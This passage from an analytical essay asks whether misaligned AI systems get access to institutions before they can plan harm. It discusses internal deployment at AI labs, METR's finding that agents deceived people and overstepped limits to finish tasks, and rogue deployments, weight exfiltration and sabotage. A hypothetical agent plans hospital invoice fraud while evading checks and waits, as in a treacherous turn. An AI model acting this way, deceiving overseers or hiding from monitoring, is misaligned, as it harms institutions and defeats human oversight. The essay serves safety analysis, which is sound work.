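Choi also lets the firm choose between its old model and a new one. Profit at the best level of deployment is half the square of α*, so in this example a firm whose model has a capability of 1 earns more by keeping it than by switching to any model between 1 and 9. This would block inherited access only until a model above 9 is on offer. The firm then switches directly to that model, and a system far more capable than anything the firm has used before takes over the old model's account.

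All of this assumes that more capable systems are given more authority. If a firm gives each system only the access its task requires, authority need not rise with capability, and the effect weakens or disappears. Choi presents the assumption as a description of certain firms, not a general law. He cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied their access controls consistently. He considers such results consistent with the assumption but not proof of it.

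The survey also makes it harder to use the model to predict that access will shrink. Choi's firm knows how much a breach would cost and limits access accordingly, but many surveyed organisations seem to have granted access first and given less thought to the cost. They may become more careful after a serious breach, as banks perhaps already have, but until then their carelessness makes early access more likely.

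### How long the holds last

The obvious reply to the argument from withheld releases is that most holds were short. The table covers the holds on release and training.

| What was on hold | Beginning | Length or condition |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos Preview | April | Fable 5, a public model of the same class, followed on 9 June |
| Fable 5, under US government limits | June | At least a week |
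| Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra | Summer | A little over two weeks |
| Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Shelved |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November | At least six weeks |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until misuse classifiers improve |

Amodei counted four months for Mythos, which is longer than the time from the April announcement to 9 June, so he presumably started counting before the announcement or counted to a later release. Even in four months, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles only about once, compared with about six times in the two years a ministry takes to approve an assistant. The holds of 2026 have therefore contributed much less than ordinary institutional slowness to any lead that planning capability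 has over access.

Strong models also kept reaching customers through the autumn. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress, and that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, then its most powerful models, though only vetted organisations could use Mythos. The Freedom Bunker article is a weak source, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, confirms that Anthropic had updated both lines in recent months. Customers had had Fable 5.2 for three weeks when Amodei announced the pause on general release.

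Restricted release may even bring dangerous planning and sensitive access together sooner. When a developer limits a model because of its hacking ability, the organisations with the best case for using it are those that defend important networks, probably including some banks and government agencies. The model that plans best would then be used in a few of the most sensitive institutions before an ordinary manufacturer could get it, although institutions vetted for access presumably also monitor it closely.

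The reply is weaker against holds on release that have no end date, as the two most recent ones do not. If Anthropic's classifiers take a year to improve, or if the people who told Mills that frontier models should stay internal win the argument, customers could fall several doublings behind. Competition might close the gap, since an open-weight model would eventually reach the same level, but that would take longer if several leading developers held back at once.

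A developer can also use an unreleased model internally, which would give the model access to at least one institution. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged the risk in response to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

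## Access inside the AI companies themselves

At an AI company, a new model gains access at almost the same time as it gains the ability to plan. Staff can start using the model as soon as its training ends, through accounts and tools they set up for earlier models. A bank may get the same model months later, or never, so the model may have detailed information about its developer and very little about the bank.

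Suppose the company that built the manufacturer's invoice system also uses its newest model to run experiments. That model could learn from the code and the staff's messages and calendars who approves a large training run, which safety tests people read closely and who is on call on Sunday night. It might also learn a little about customers from support requests, but a manufacturer asking why its invoices won't load is unlikely to mention the clerk's phone calls.

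Inside the AI companies, access came before the ability to plan dangerously, if successive models are considered together. In April 2025, when Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the best models could complete software tasks about an hour long, and Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Later models took over work that people had already arranged for AI to do. Other companies often need weeks to replace a model in an application, but a developer knows its next model is coming and can prepare for it.

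### Plans that need only the company

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR, the nonprofit that developed the time horizon measure, listed some of what a misaligned model could attempt before its release: sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights to computers the company doesn't control, or gathering human supporters through persuasion or coercion. The table adds three other plans and lists separately what each one depends on.

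| Plan | Knowledge of the developer | Knowledge of other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging research | How staff run and check experiments | None |
| Gathering supporters among the staff | Who has influence and who might sympathise | Little |
| Running unauthorised copies on company computers | How the company assigns and tracks computing power | None |
| Influencing the aims of the next model | How staff choose training data and tests | None at first |
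| Copying its weights out | How the company guards them | Who would run the copy, and who might notice |
| Defrauding the manufacturer | None | The clerk's phone calls |

A model with deep access to its developer could plan the first four without any important knowledge gap. For copying the weights out, the model might be well informed about the steps inside the company, but the copy would then have to find computers and avoid attention in places it knew only from public sources.

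A capable internal model can also discover the developer's security flaws. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Most of the issues were probably minor, and fixing them makes several of the plans in the table harder, but a model that helps with such a search sees each flaw before anyone has fixed it.

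### Why the best models might stay inside

Apollo's paper argues that developers will have growing reasons to keep their strongest systems to themselves. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do their work may be worth more used internally than sold. The leading company can use its best model to extend its lead. It may then release less, partly to keep rivals from learning what it has. Apollo expects a growing number of systems to be used only internally, some of them permanently.

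An internal system may also have fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Apollo's main worry is *scheming*, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A company could unknowingly assign its AI research to a scheming system, or use it in place of safety researchers. The system could then accumulate access and resources through ordinary work, with nobody checking for scheming. Apollo also considers how the company's leaders might use such a system, and warns that a company could secretly gather enough power to threaten democratic government.

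Apollo acknowledged that much is unknown about how companies use AI internally, and it based much of its argument on a forecast from their incentives. In 2026 developers did hold strong models back, as Apollo forecast, but the reasons they gave were about safety, and Anthropic described holding back as a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Claude Mythos. Companies also have a strong reason to keep selling, because they need revenue to pay for training. But a company that withholds a model for safety reasons can still use it for research, so it may gain the competitive advantage Apollo described without seeking it.

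Several of Apollo's recommendations would reduce what a new model could learn about its developer. The developer would test a model for scheming before any internal use, give different staff different levels of access to it, and set up one body to decide on internal deployment and another to monitor it.

### How long models have stayed inside

Companies rarely say when staff begin using a model, so most estimates of how long they use it before release are minimums. For GPT-5, one such minimum is based on outside testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, apparently the longest documented testing period among recent models. OpenAI's own staff presumably had the model for at least as long.

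Anthropic deployed the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks later, on 9 June. This gap probably explains Amodei's count of four months, since Tech Trenches reports that he counted from February to June. Anthropic also gave Mythos to selected partners before the public could use anything comparable, so it wasn't strictly internal for all of that time.

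METR's November study of Anthropic revealed several more unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, the one METR calls Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Model 2 was still unreleased at least three months after its training ended. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the study came out, and either could be one of these models under its public name. The study also lists a model from 2022 that was never released, so keeping a model internal is not entirely new.

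These cases are too few to establish a trend towards longer internal use. But the same delay before public release matters more as progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a four-week delay means that the longest tasks the public model can complete are about 15% shorter than those the internal model can. With a 15-week delay, the internal model can complete tasks nearly twice as long as the public model can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same 15-week delay would make them more than three times as long.

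### METR's assessment of four companies

The best public evidence on what internal agents could do with their access is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March and included the first weeks of Mythos's internal use.

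METR asked whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, agents might keep working on the company's computers after an experiment has ended, for a purpose nobody gave them. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

| | METR's question | Some of what it found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | They could complete large software projects but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. |
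| Motive | Would they attempt such actions? | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. |

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In its later summary, METR specified that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

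METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats to finish a programming task might start a small rogue deployment to get more computing power, but it would have little reason to keep the deployment running after the task was done.

For these four companies in early 2026, the result supports the view that access came first. Agents were already doing significant engineering work there but could not have hidden anything large from people looking for it. That could change quickly. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months", and the breaches of outside organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the summer came after the assessment ended.

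METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of its process. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

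These limits probably affect the details more than the overall finding, since METR stands by its conclusions and, needing the companies' cooperation, had little reason to exaggerate the danger. But outsiders can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, but that companies have given it free access to models for its evaluations and research.

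METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. Its November study covered only Anthropic and concentrated on how fast the company's models were improving, so it does not replace that exercise. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That assessment could eventually show how Anthropic's internal agents have changed, but it would not cover the other three companies.

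Without outside assessments, the public has to rely on what developers say about themselves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

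### Why delaying release alone might not help

A common approach to AI safety is to test a model after training and release it only once it passes. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that this can do harm if the developer keeps using the model internally and building new models.

The scenario begins with a developer using a model internally for AI research. The model helps build a better one, which the developer releases. If the new model has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does so. Otherwise, the developer uses it for research inside the company, and the cycle repeats.

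The author thinks a model needs more capability to take over from inside its developer than after a wide release. Even so, concentrating safety work on the moment of release could be a mistake, because the aims of a model that is able to take over depend on the internal model that built it. If a misaligned model has fully automated AI research, testing its successor just before release is probably too late.

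Such a plan works around most of an internal model's knowledge gaps. A misaligned model at the developer needs to know how the developer trains models, which it learns from its work. It doesn't need to know how the manufacturer checks its payments, because it can leave the manufacturer to a successor that will be deployed there. This is the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe. But the first model would have to shape its successor's aims reliably, which people have not yet learned to do.

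In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research at its company in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than people, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. Nobody acts effectively, partly because the public models are months behind the company's internal ones. One of Agent-5's descendants kills humanity in 2030. AI Futures Notes uses the story to argue that people would have to intervene before the leaders trusted Agent-5.

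The scenario illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but that acceleration came mostly from people using AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat. A model that only assists could still influence its successor, but people would have more chances to notice.

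A developer might instead train a dangerous model and never release it. AI Futures Notes argues that this is very unlikely to work. A model able to take over might seem safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition between companies or countries would push towards releasing something so useful. The model might also escape, or someone might steal its weights.

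The most obvious objection to early release is that it gives a powerful model to anyone who wants help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The author replies that the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos was quite low in mid-2026, but concedes that delaying the first models where the risk isn't low would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect of delay is less clear, because gradual release shows people what the models can do and gives more defenders access to them. Over the longer term the author expects delay to be harmful, because the most important factor would then be how well society had handled the arrival of far more powerful AI.

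That reply is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A company can use the same model to find and fix its own software flaws, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. The author also thinks biological weapons probably favour attackers more, but adds that developers can train models to refuse requests for help with them without hurting defenders much. The author thinks the largest downside of early release is plausibly that rivals can use the model to speed up their own research.

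The practical recommendation is that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. Ideally, once models are nearly able to automate AI research, companies would release each one to the public before using it for their own research. This would give institutions more experience with strong models before developers used those models to build stronger ones. It would also give a misaligned model access to those institutions sooner, so the recommendation makes sense only if the aims a model passes to its successors are more dangerous than what it could do with that access.

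### A wait before building the next model

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei announced the rule on 30 November. Tech Trenches reports that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times, he thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

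A wait of 60 to 90 days would have a considerably larger effect than one of 14 days. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training about five or six weeks apart. As a rough illustration, suppose that work on each model began when the last one was finished. With a 14-day wait, a model would still be available for at least three weeks of work on its successor. With a 60-day wait it would miss that successor entirely, and with a 90-day wait it would miss the next two. The longer waits would give people time to study a model before it influenced any other. In practice, work on successive models overlaps, so the real effect would be less clear-cut.

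Even 14 days could help if the company used them to look for misalignment. But the rule limits what a new model may work on, and the model can learn about the company from almost any work. The rule also exempts safety research, which is particularly sensitive because a misaligned model helping with it would see how its developer tests for misalignment and what the tests miss. Apollo had warned about this use. Barring new models from safety research as well would prevent this for 14 days, but it would also deprive safety researchers of their best assistant while other research continued with the previous model.

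Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the rule, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The second problem is probably harder, since a better method for training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more capable. Outside evaluators could check some of this. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed a law that would place evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. It would also require risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or deploy them internally, and let regulators block either step if the risk was unacceptable.

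The rule does not follow the order that AI Futures Notes recommends. Anthropic has set no end date for its pause on the general release of new frontier models, but those models may help build their successors after a two-week wait. Unless the pause ends very soon, a new model could be shaping the next generation long before the public has used it. Anthropic has narrowed the gap by delaying the full internal deployment of one model, and Scripps News reports that Amodei described the company's delays to both internal and commercial launches as costly.

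## Whether early access would fill the gaps in an AI's knowledge

A model that works at its own developer learns about the company from its daily tasks. At a hospital or a bank, the argument for early access relies on weaker models having worked there first and left information that a stronger model can use. Their years of use fill a gap in the stronger model's knowledge only if the early system could see the missing fact, somebody recorded it so that it doesn't exist only in people's habits and relationships, it reaches the later system that does the planning, and it is still true by then.

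Suppose a hospital gives its purchasing office an AI assistant in 2026. The assistant drafts orders, matches them with invoices and reads the office's mail, but it is far too weak to run a scheme. In 2028 the hospital switches to a much stronger model, which keeps the old permissions and is misaligned. It plans to get money by posing as a supplier of wound dressings. The scheme would require knowing who approves new suppliers, when staff buy outside the official catalogue, and who would notice an unfamiliar name on an invoice.

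### What the assistant can see

Hospital purchasing does not all pass through one system. *Factors influencing procurement behaviour and decision-making* (Boulding and Hinrichs-Krapels, 2021) examines a London health service trust with 23 hospitals and 96 clinics. It draws on about 70 hours of observation in the trust's procurement department and interviews with 15 people who ordered supplies. The trust was using six ordering and administration systems, so an assistant connected to one of them might see nothing in the other five. Most interviewees had at some time bought something outside the trust's agreements with suppliers. One of them, whose supplies had not arrived on a Monday, phoned the company, gave it a cost code to charge, and was told off when the bill came.

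The assistant would miss that phone call, but it would probably see the bill. A few invoices with no matching order would suggest that the hospital sometimes pays for goods nobody ordered through the catalogue, which would be very useful for a false supplier to know. The invoices would not show whether the office pays because it trusts the supplier or because it trusts the person who rang. Other purchases leave even fewer records. One ward at the trust got a washing machine by asking a charity to pay for it.

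The interviews date from 2017 and cover one trust, and Boulding and Hinrichs-Krapels do not claim that other trusts work the same way. Software companies have since been trying to combine hospital purchasing data. GHX (2026), which runs a trading network for hospitals and their suppliers, announced a platform that combines invoices, payments and data from hospitals' accounting and stock-management software. GHX expects the platform to learn from activity across the network, so an outside company would hold some knowledge of a hospital's purchasing, and the hospital's own assistant might not have access to it.

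An AI system can have access to a lot of data without the power to buy anything. In Genesis Automation Healthcare's 2026 press release *Following Its AHRMM26 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program*, the company's president says that its agent for hospital supplies makes recommendations and acts only if a professional chooses to follow them. The prototype nevertheless drew on records of 1.64 million surgical procedures.

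### What people have written down

An AI system that can open every file still has to find the right one. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) tested a purchasing assistant on ten requests from employees of an invented company. Nine documents contained the company's 11 purchasing rules along with irrelevant material, and the assistant had to create each purchase request correctly or refuse it. They ran the test with both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

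| What the assistant could use | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Correct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Passages that resembled the request | 70% | 80% |
| Separate rules, extracted from the documents in advance | 88% | 95% |

Access to the files closed much of the gap, but ordinary search left some of it open. When an employee asked for notebooks, the search missed a rule that every purchase needs a cost centre, because the rule was in a finance policy unrelated to notebooks. A rule that would defeat a fraud could easily be in a similarly unrelated document. The test was small, though, and a stronger model would probably search more thoroughly. The test also left out unwritten rules, since Kirchdorfer and colleagues had put every rule into the documents.

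Records can also be wrong. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of how nurses get round official procedures, describes nurses who gave medicines early and then waited until the scheduled time to enter them in the electronic record. They told colleagues informally that the patient had already had the dose. A model with only the records would infer that the nurses gave these medicines on schedule.

One way around missing records is to study experts' decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that these decisions reflect knowledge the experts cannot put into words, so a language model can infer it from them. The purchasing assistant could do this with the approval log. If one manager approves every order from a familiar supplier within minutes and questions the rest, two years of entries would show the pattern. The method needs a record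 of the decisions, so it would not work for the telephone orders.

The assistant could also learn by asking employees. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questioned the employees of simulated companies to reconstruct a description of a database table after parts of the description had spread among the staff. It achieved 94.9% recall, often without contacting the employee the information came from. Real employees are less forthcoming. One nurse in the workarounds study said in an interview that they never used workarounds, although the researchers had seen them do it.

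Using AI may lead organisations to write more down. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes that organisations put what their software engineers know about local practice into short files, called skills, that agents read directly. Kirchdorfer and colleagues want companies to keep a shared store of rules, where people's repeated corrections of an agent could become new rules after an expert reviews them. If the purchasing office adopted such a system, a clerk who kept telling the assistant not to query a certain supplier's late invoices could turn a private habit into a written rule. This is probably the best reason to expect early access to fill gaps in the hospital's older records.

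### What reaches the next model

The 2028 model can use what the 2026 assistant learned only if it was stored somewhere. It may be in the hospital's own systems, where a successor can read it once it is deployed there, or the supplier may have trained later models on it, in which case it is in their weights.

Notes that one model keeps can help another. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave two models 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. After each attempt, the model wrote down a short rule. If it had failed, it saw the correct actions before writing the rule. Each model then attempted the tasks with the other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than without notes, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 7 points higher. The notes came from the same tasks, so notes like these would probably help the hospital's 2028 model less with a new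 kind of problem. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

How much the notes would help depends largely on which model wrote them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small models, Llama and Qwen, 48 invented histories with 160 questions about each. With the full history, Llama answered 71% correctly and Qwen 91%. With only their own notes, they scored 38% and 47%. Qwen took better notes than Llama, and its score fell another 13 points when it used Llama's. An upgrade at the hospital would resemble that last case, because the new model would rely on notes written by a weaker one.

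Most of the loss occurred when the model left facts out of its notes. Rewriting the notes later without the original history never brought the new model back to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Larger models would probably omit less. Records with fixed fields, such as a project and its deadline, transferred to the new model almost perfectly, which suggests that a hospital's database of orders would carry over better than its AI assistant's written notes.

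A model may also leave out of its notes whatever it does without being told. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that lessons written by GPT-6 Astra improved other models' performance on simple robot tasks. But Astra always closed the robot's gripper fully on an object, so it never wrote down that step, and models without this habit did not learn it from the notes. In *MemCollab* (2026), memory copied directly from another model could work worse than memory drawn from a model's own experience. A strong model might therefore do better by reading the hospital's mail instead of its predecessor's notes.

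### Retention and training

The supplier's terms determine whether the assistant's experience gets into later models' weights. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering immediate deletion to business customers who used its strongest models, the Mythos and Fable lines. It began keeping their prompts and the models' responses for 30 days, or longer if its systems flag them or the law requires it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes apparent only across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that many regulated firms could not use the models because they could not accept an outside company holding such material.

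On 23 November Anthropic began to roll out different terms. Customers must still keep the prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can now store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the data.

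Anthropic said in June that it would not train on the retained data. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, contains a broader promise never to train on enterprise data "without explicit permission". The promise covers only Anthropic, and customers can still give permission. But if the hospital uses Anthropic's models and does not give permission, the 2028 model's weights should contain nothing from the purchasing office. Anthropic also could not combine what its models had seen at 500 hospitals, so a model planning against all of them would have to learn about each one from inside.

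The 30 days are a minimum. The Stack reports that customers store the logs under their own retention policies, so a hospital could keep them for years. Even then, its security staff would probably store them where the purchasing assistant couldn't access them. A log of what the assistant read is also much less useful than the material itself, such as the mail, which would remain even if the log were deleted.

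The table follows five pieces of information from 2026 to 2028, on the assumption that the hospital has not given permission for training.

| Information in 2026 | What remains in 2028 | Whether the new model can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail about who approves large orders | Stored files | Yes, from its first day |
| The assistant's note that a ward often orders late | The assistant's memory, if the hospital keeps it | Yes, but any detail the assistant omitted may be lost |
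| The assistant's prompts and responses | Logs, if the hospital keeps them beyond 30 days | Only with permission to open them |
| Patterns the assistant could have taught a later model | No training data | No |
| Why a nurse trusts one supplier and rings it directly | Nothing, apart from some invoices | Only by guessing or asking |

The new terms may also widen access. One customer quoted in Anthropic's September statement said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it could not before. The statement is promotional, but the effect is plausible because the earlier rule had kept regulated firms away. If the customer is right, terms that keep a hospital's secrets out of a model's weights will also bring AI into more offices that hold such secrets.

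### What is still true two years later

Information about people goes out of date quickly. A staff member at the London trust remembered a contact in procurement who "was very very good" and would talk callers through a problem, but who had left by the time of the interview. If the 2026 assistant had noted that she could get a stuck order moving, the 2028 model would rely on that note and try to reach someone who no longer worked there.

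Rules also change. Kirchdorfer and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts invoices from preferred suppliers when the price is less than €250 off the agreed amount, and later lowers the limit to €100. After the change, a person would examine a false invoice that was €200 too high, which the old rule would have let through. General habits may last longer than names and limits. Boulding and Hinrichs-Krapels doubted that new purchasing software would end the trust's workarounds, so staff could well still order by telephone sometimes after the telephone numbers have changed.

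### Permissions and records waiting for the next model

A fact carried forward from 2026 has to meet all four conditions. A fact that the 2028 model reads in an up-to-date file mostly has to meet only the first two, because it goes straight to the system doing the planning and has had little time to go stale. If each condition held for 80% of the relevant facts, 41% would meet all four and 64% would meet the first two. A plan that depended on five such facts would have all of them about 1% of the time if they were carried forward from 2026, and 11% of the time if the model read them in current files. The 80% is invented, and the calculation treats the facts as independent when a single long email might contain all five, but reading current files has the advantage whenever old facts can get lost or go out of date.

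Early access may therefore matter less for what old models learned than for the permissions and records already in place for new ones. A second hospital that allowed no AI in its purchasing office until 2028 would also have a mail archive, which a strong model could read soon after getting an account. But the hospital would not have an account already open, or the rules, corrections and connected databases that the first hospital built up to make its assistant work. How much that matters depends on how long the second hospital takes to approve its assistant and how much of its practice remains unwritten.

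On this view, early access would close most of the knowledge gaps at the first hospital in the days or weeks after the strong model arrived, not in the years before. During that time the model would have to look for what it needed, and a purchasing assistant that suddenly read two years of approval disputes might attract attention. When the hospital changes models, deleting the old assistant's notes would achieve little if the new model could open the whole archive, so reviewing what the account can read would be more effective.

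### How institutions change in response

Over two years with an assistant, the hospital also learns how AI goes wrong, and it may change its checks as a result. Some of this is already happening. Anthropic reports that companies which have long monitored their staff for insider threats now want better monitoring of agents. Help Net Security points out that under the new terms, customers have to find people to deal with the alerts. Genesis Automation Healthcare is asking hospitals to decide how far to trust its agent.

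A later plan might depend on checks that were added after the older records were written. The 2028 model may not know who reads the alerts or what triggers them. Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period of activity its software examines at once, which a system trying to spread out its suspicious actions would need to know. The 2026 mail could even mislead the model. It describes an office that paid for telephone orders after a mild rebuke. If the office now holds every invoice that lacks a purchase order, a model that relied on the old mail would be more confident that such an invoice would be paid than a model that had read nothing.

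How far this protects the hospital depends on what its staff have learned. The 2026 assistant made the mistakes of a weak system, perhaps inventing a catalogue number or refusing a proper request. Staff who have become good at catching such errors may be no better at recognising a plausible supplier that does not exist. They may also check less if the assistant makes few mistakes. If the hospital writes its new checks into the rules its assistant reads, the 2028 model will read them too. A check made by telephone and recorded where the assistant has no access would be much harder for that model to find.

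## Whether a capable system without access would act from ignorance and be noticed

An AI system may suspect that an institution makes some checks by telephone, even if it can't find them. If AI systems can plan dangerously before they have broad access, many early misaligned systems will face this kind of uncertainty. Whether people get a warning depends on how such a system responds to this uncertainty and whether anyone understands the result.

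### Acting, waiting and finding out

Suppose the manufacturer has just installed its invoice agent, which can see only the invoice queue. The agent is trying to get money and can plan the fraud. It can submit the large invoice and risk someone checking it. It can wait until the company gives it access to the treasury office's mail. Or it can try to find out how the company checks payments, perhaps by sending a small test invoice, asking the clerk a routine-sounding question, or opening files it isn't supposed to.

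A capable system is most likely to give people a warning if it acts at once. If it waits, there is nothing for anyone to see. If it tries to find out more first, it leaves small traces, but they are ambiguous. Security staff who catch the agent looking in the wrong folder still don't know what it wanted.

An agent has reason to wait and search for information only if it suspects it is missing something. Ignorance therefore probably leads to failure more often through overconfidence than through a deliberate gamble.

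### The treacherous turn

The best-known argument that an AI would wait before acting against people is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). Goertzel (2015) quotes the definition in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of the book. In this definition, an AI cooperates with people while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. When it becomes strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation", removes all rivals to its power and starts to reshape the world according to its own aims.

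LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for a weak AI to cooperate with people and seem friendly. The AI gains more from trading with people than from fighting them, and programmers who saw its real aims might shut it down or change those aims. Neither reason applies to an AI that can take what it wants and resist being shut down.

Bostrom's definition is about strength, but it extends easily to knowledge. An agent that doesn't know about the clerk is weak for the purposes of the fraud, however well it plans. Waiting also requires very little of it, since it only has to match invoices accurately, as an honest agent would. If its good work earns it more permissions, waiting is also a way to get the knowledge.

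The agent might not have to pretend. If it sees no workable plan, doing its job may be its best option for now. Its good record would then be real, but the company could learn little from it about what the agent will do once it has read the mail.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build human-level AI, replied that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but that there is no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested using simulations and experiments with AI systems below human level to study the conditions under which they turn on people.

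### The sordid stumble

Goertzel made a fuller argument in a 2015 blog post, which he followed up that November with *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*. A version carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) sets out what he called the Value Learning Thesis. It concerns a system that people teach human values, consistently and in real situations, as it develops from below human intelligence to about the human level. The system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such a system will very probably come to hold those values, because holding them is much simpler than faking them. He compares faking to keeping up a web of lies, which quickly gets complicated.

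According to LessWrong, people sometimes call Goertzel's scenario a "sordid stumble". The name fits the other half of the argument. If faking good values is hard, a system with bad ones will reveal them before it becomes skilled at deception, and its developers will have time to respond.

Goertzel built on an argument by Richard Loosemore. Critics of AI often imagine a machine that is told to make people happy and decides to rewire their brains. Loosemore pointed out that such a machine would be ignoring nearly everything it knew about what the instruction meant. If it did that with one instruction, it should do the same with others. It might write a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one, and its programmers would notice the fault long before it became dangerous.

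This is a good argument about systems that misread their instructions, but it is weaker against a system that understands them perfectly and follows them for now because that suits it. The invoice agent only has to match invoices, not fake all of human morality, and nothing in matching invoices would show that it wants the money. Goertzel accepts in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the journal version of his argument, that his theses are far from proven, though he considers them more solid than Bostrom's.

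LessWrong lists questions that divide the two views, such as how common deception is and whether it is easier to make an AI capable than to align it. Many tasks reward general capability, but few reward having exactly human goals, which makes an early, noticeable mistake less likely. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) built the disagreement into a risk model and found that differences in expert judgement can substantially change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

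Both men could also be right, but about different generations of AI. Early systems might make noticeable mistakes, and their developers might train away every fault they could see. Any system that was still misaligned after that would have faults the developers could not see. The warning would then come from weak planners, some years before the most dangerous ones appeared.

### When poor odds are worth taking

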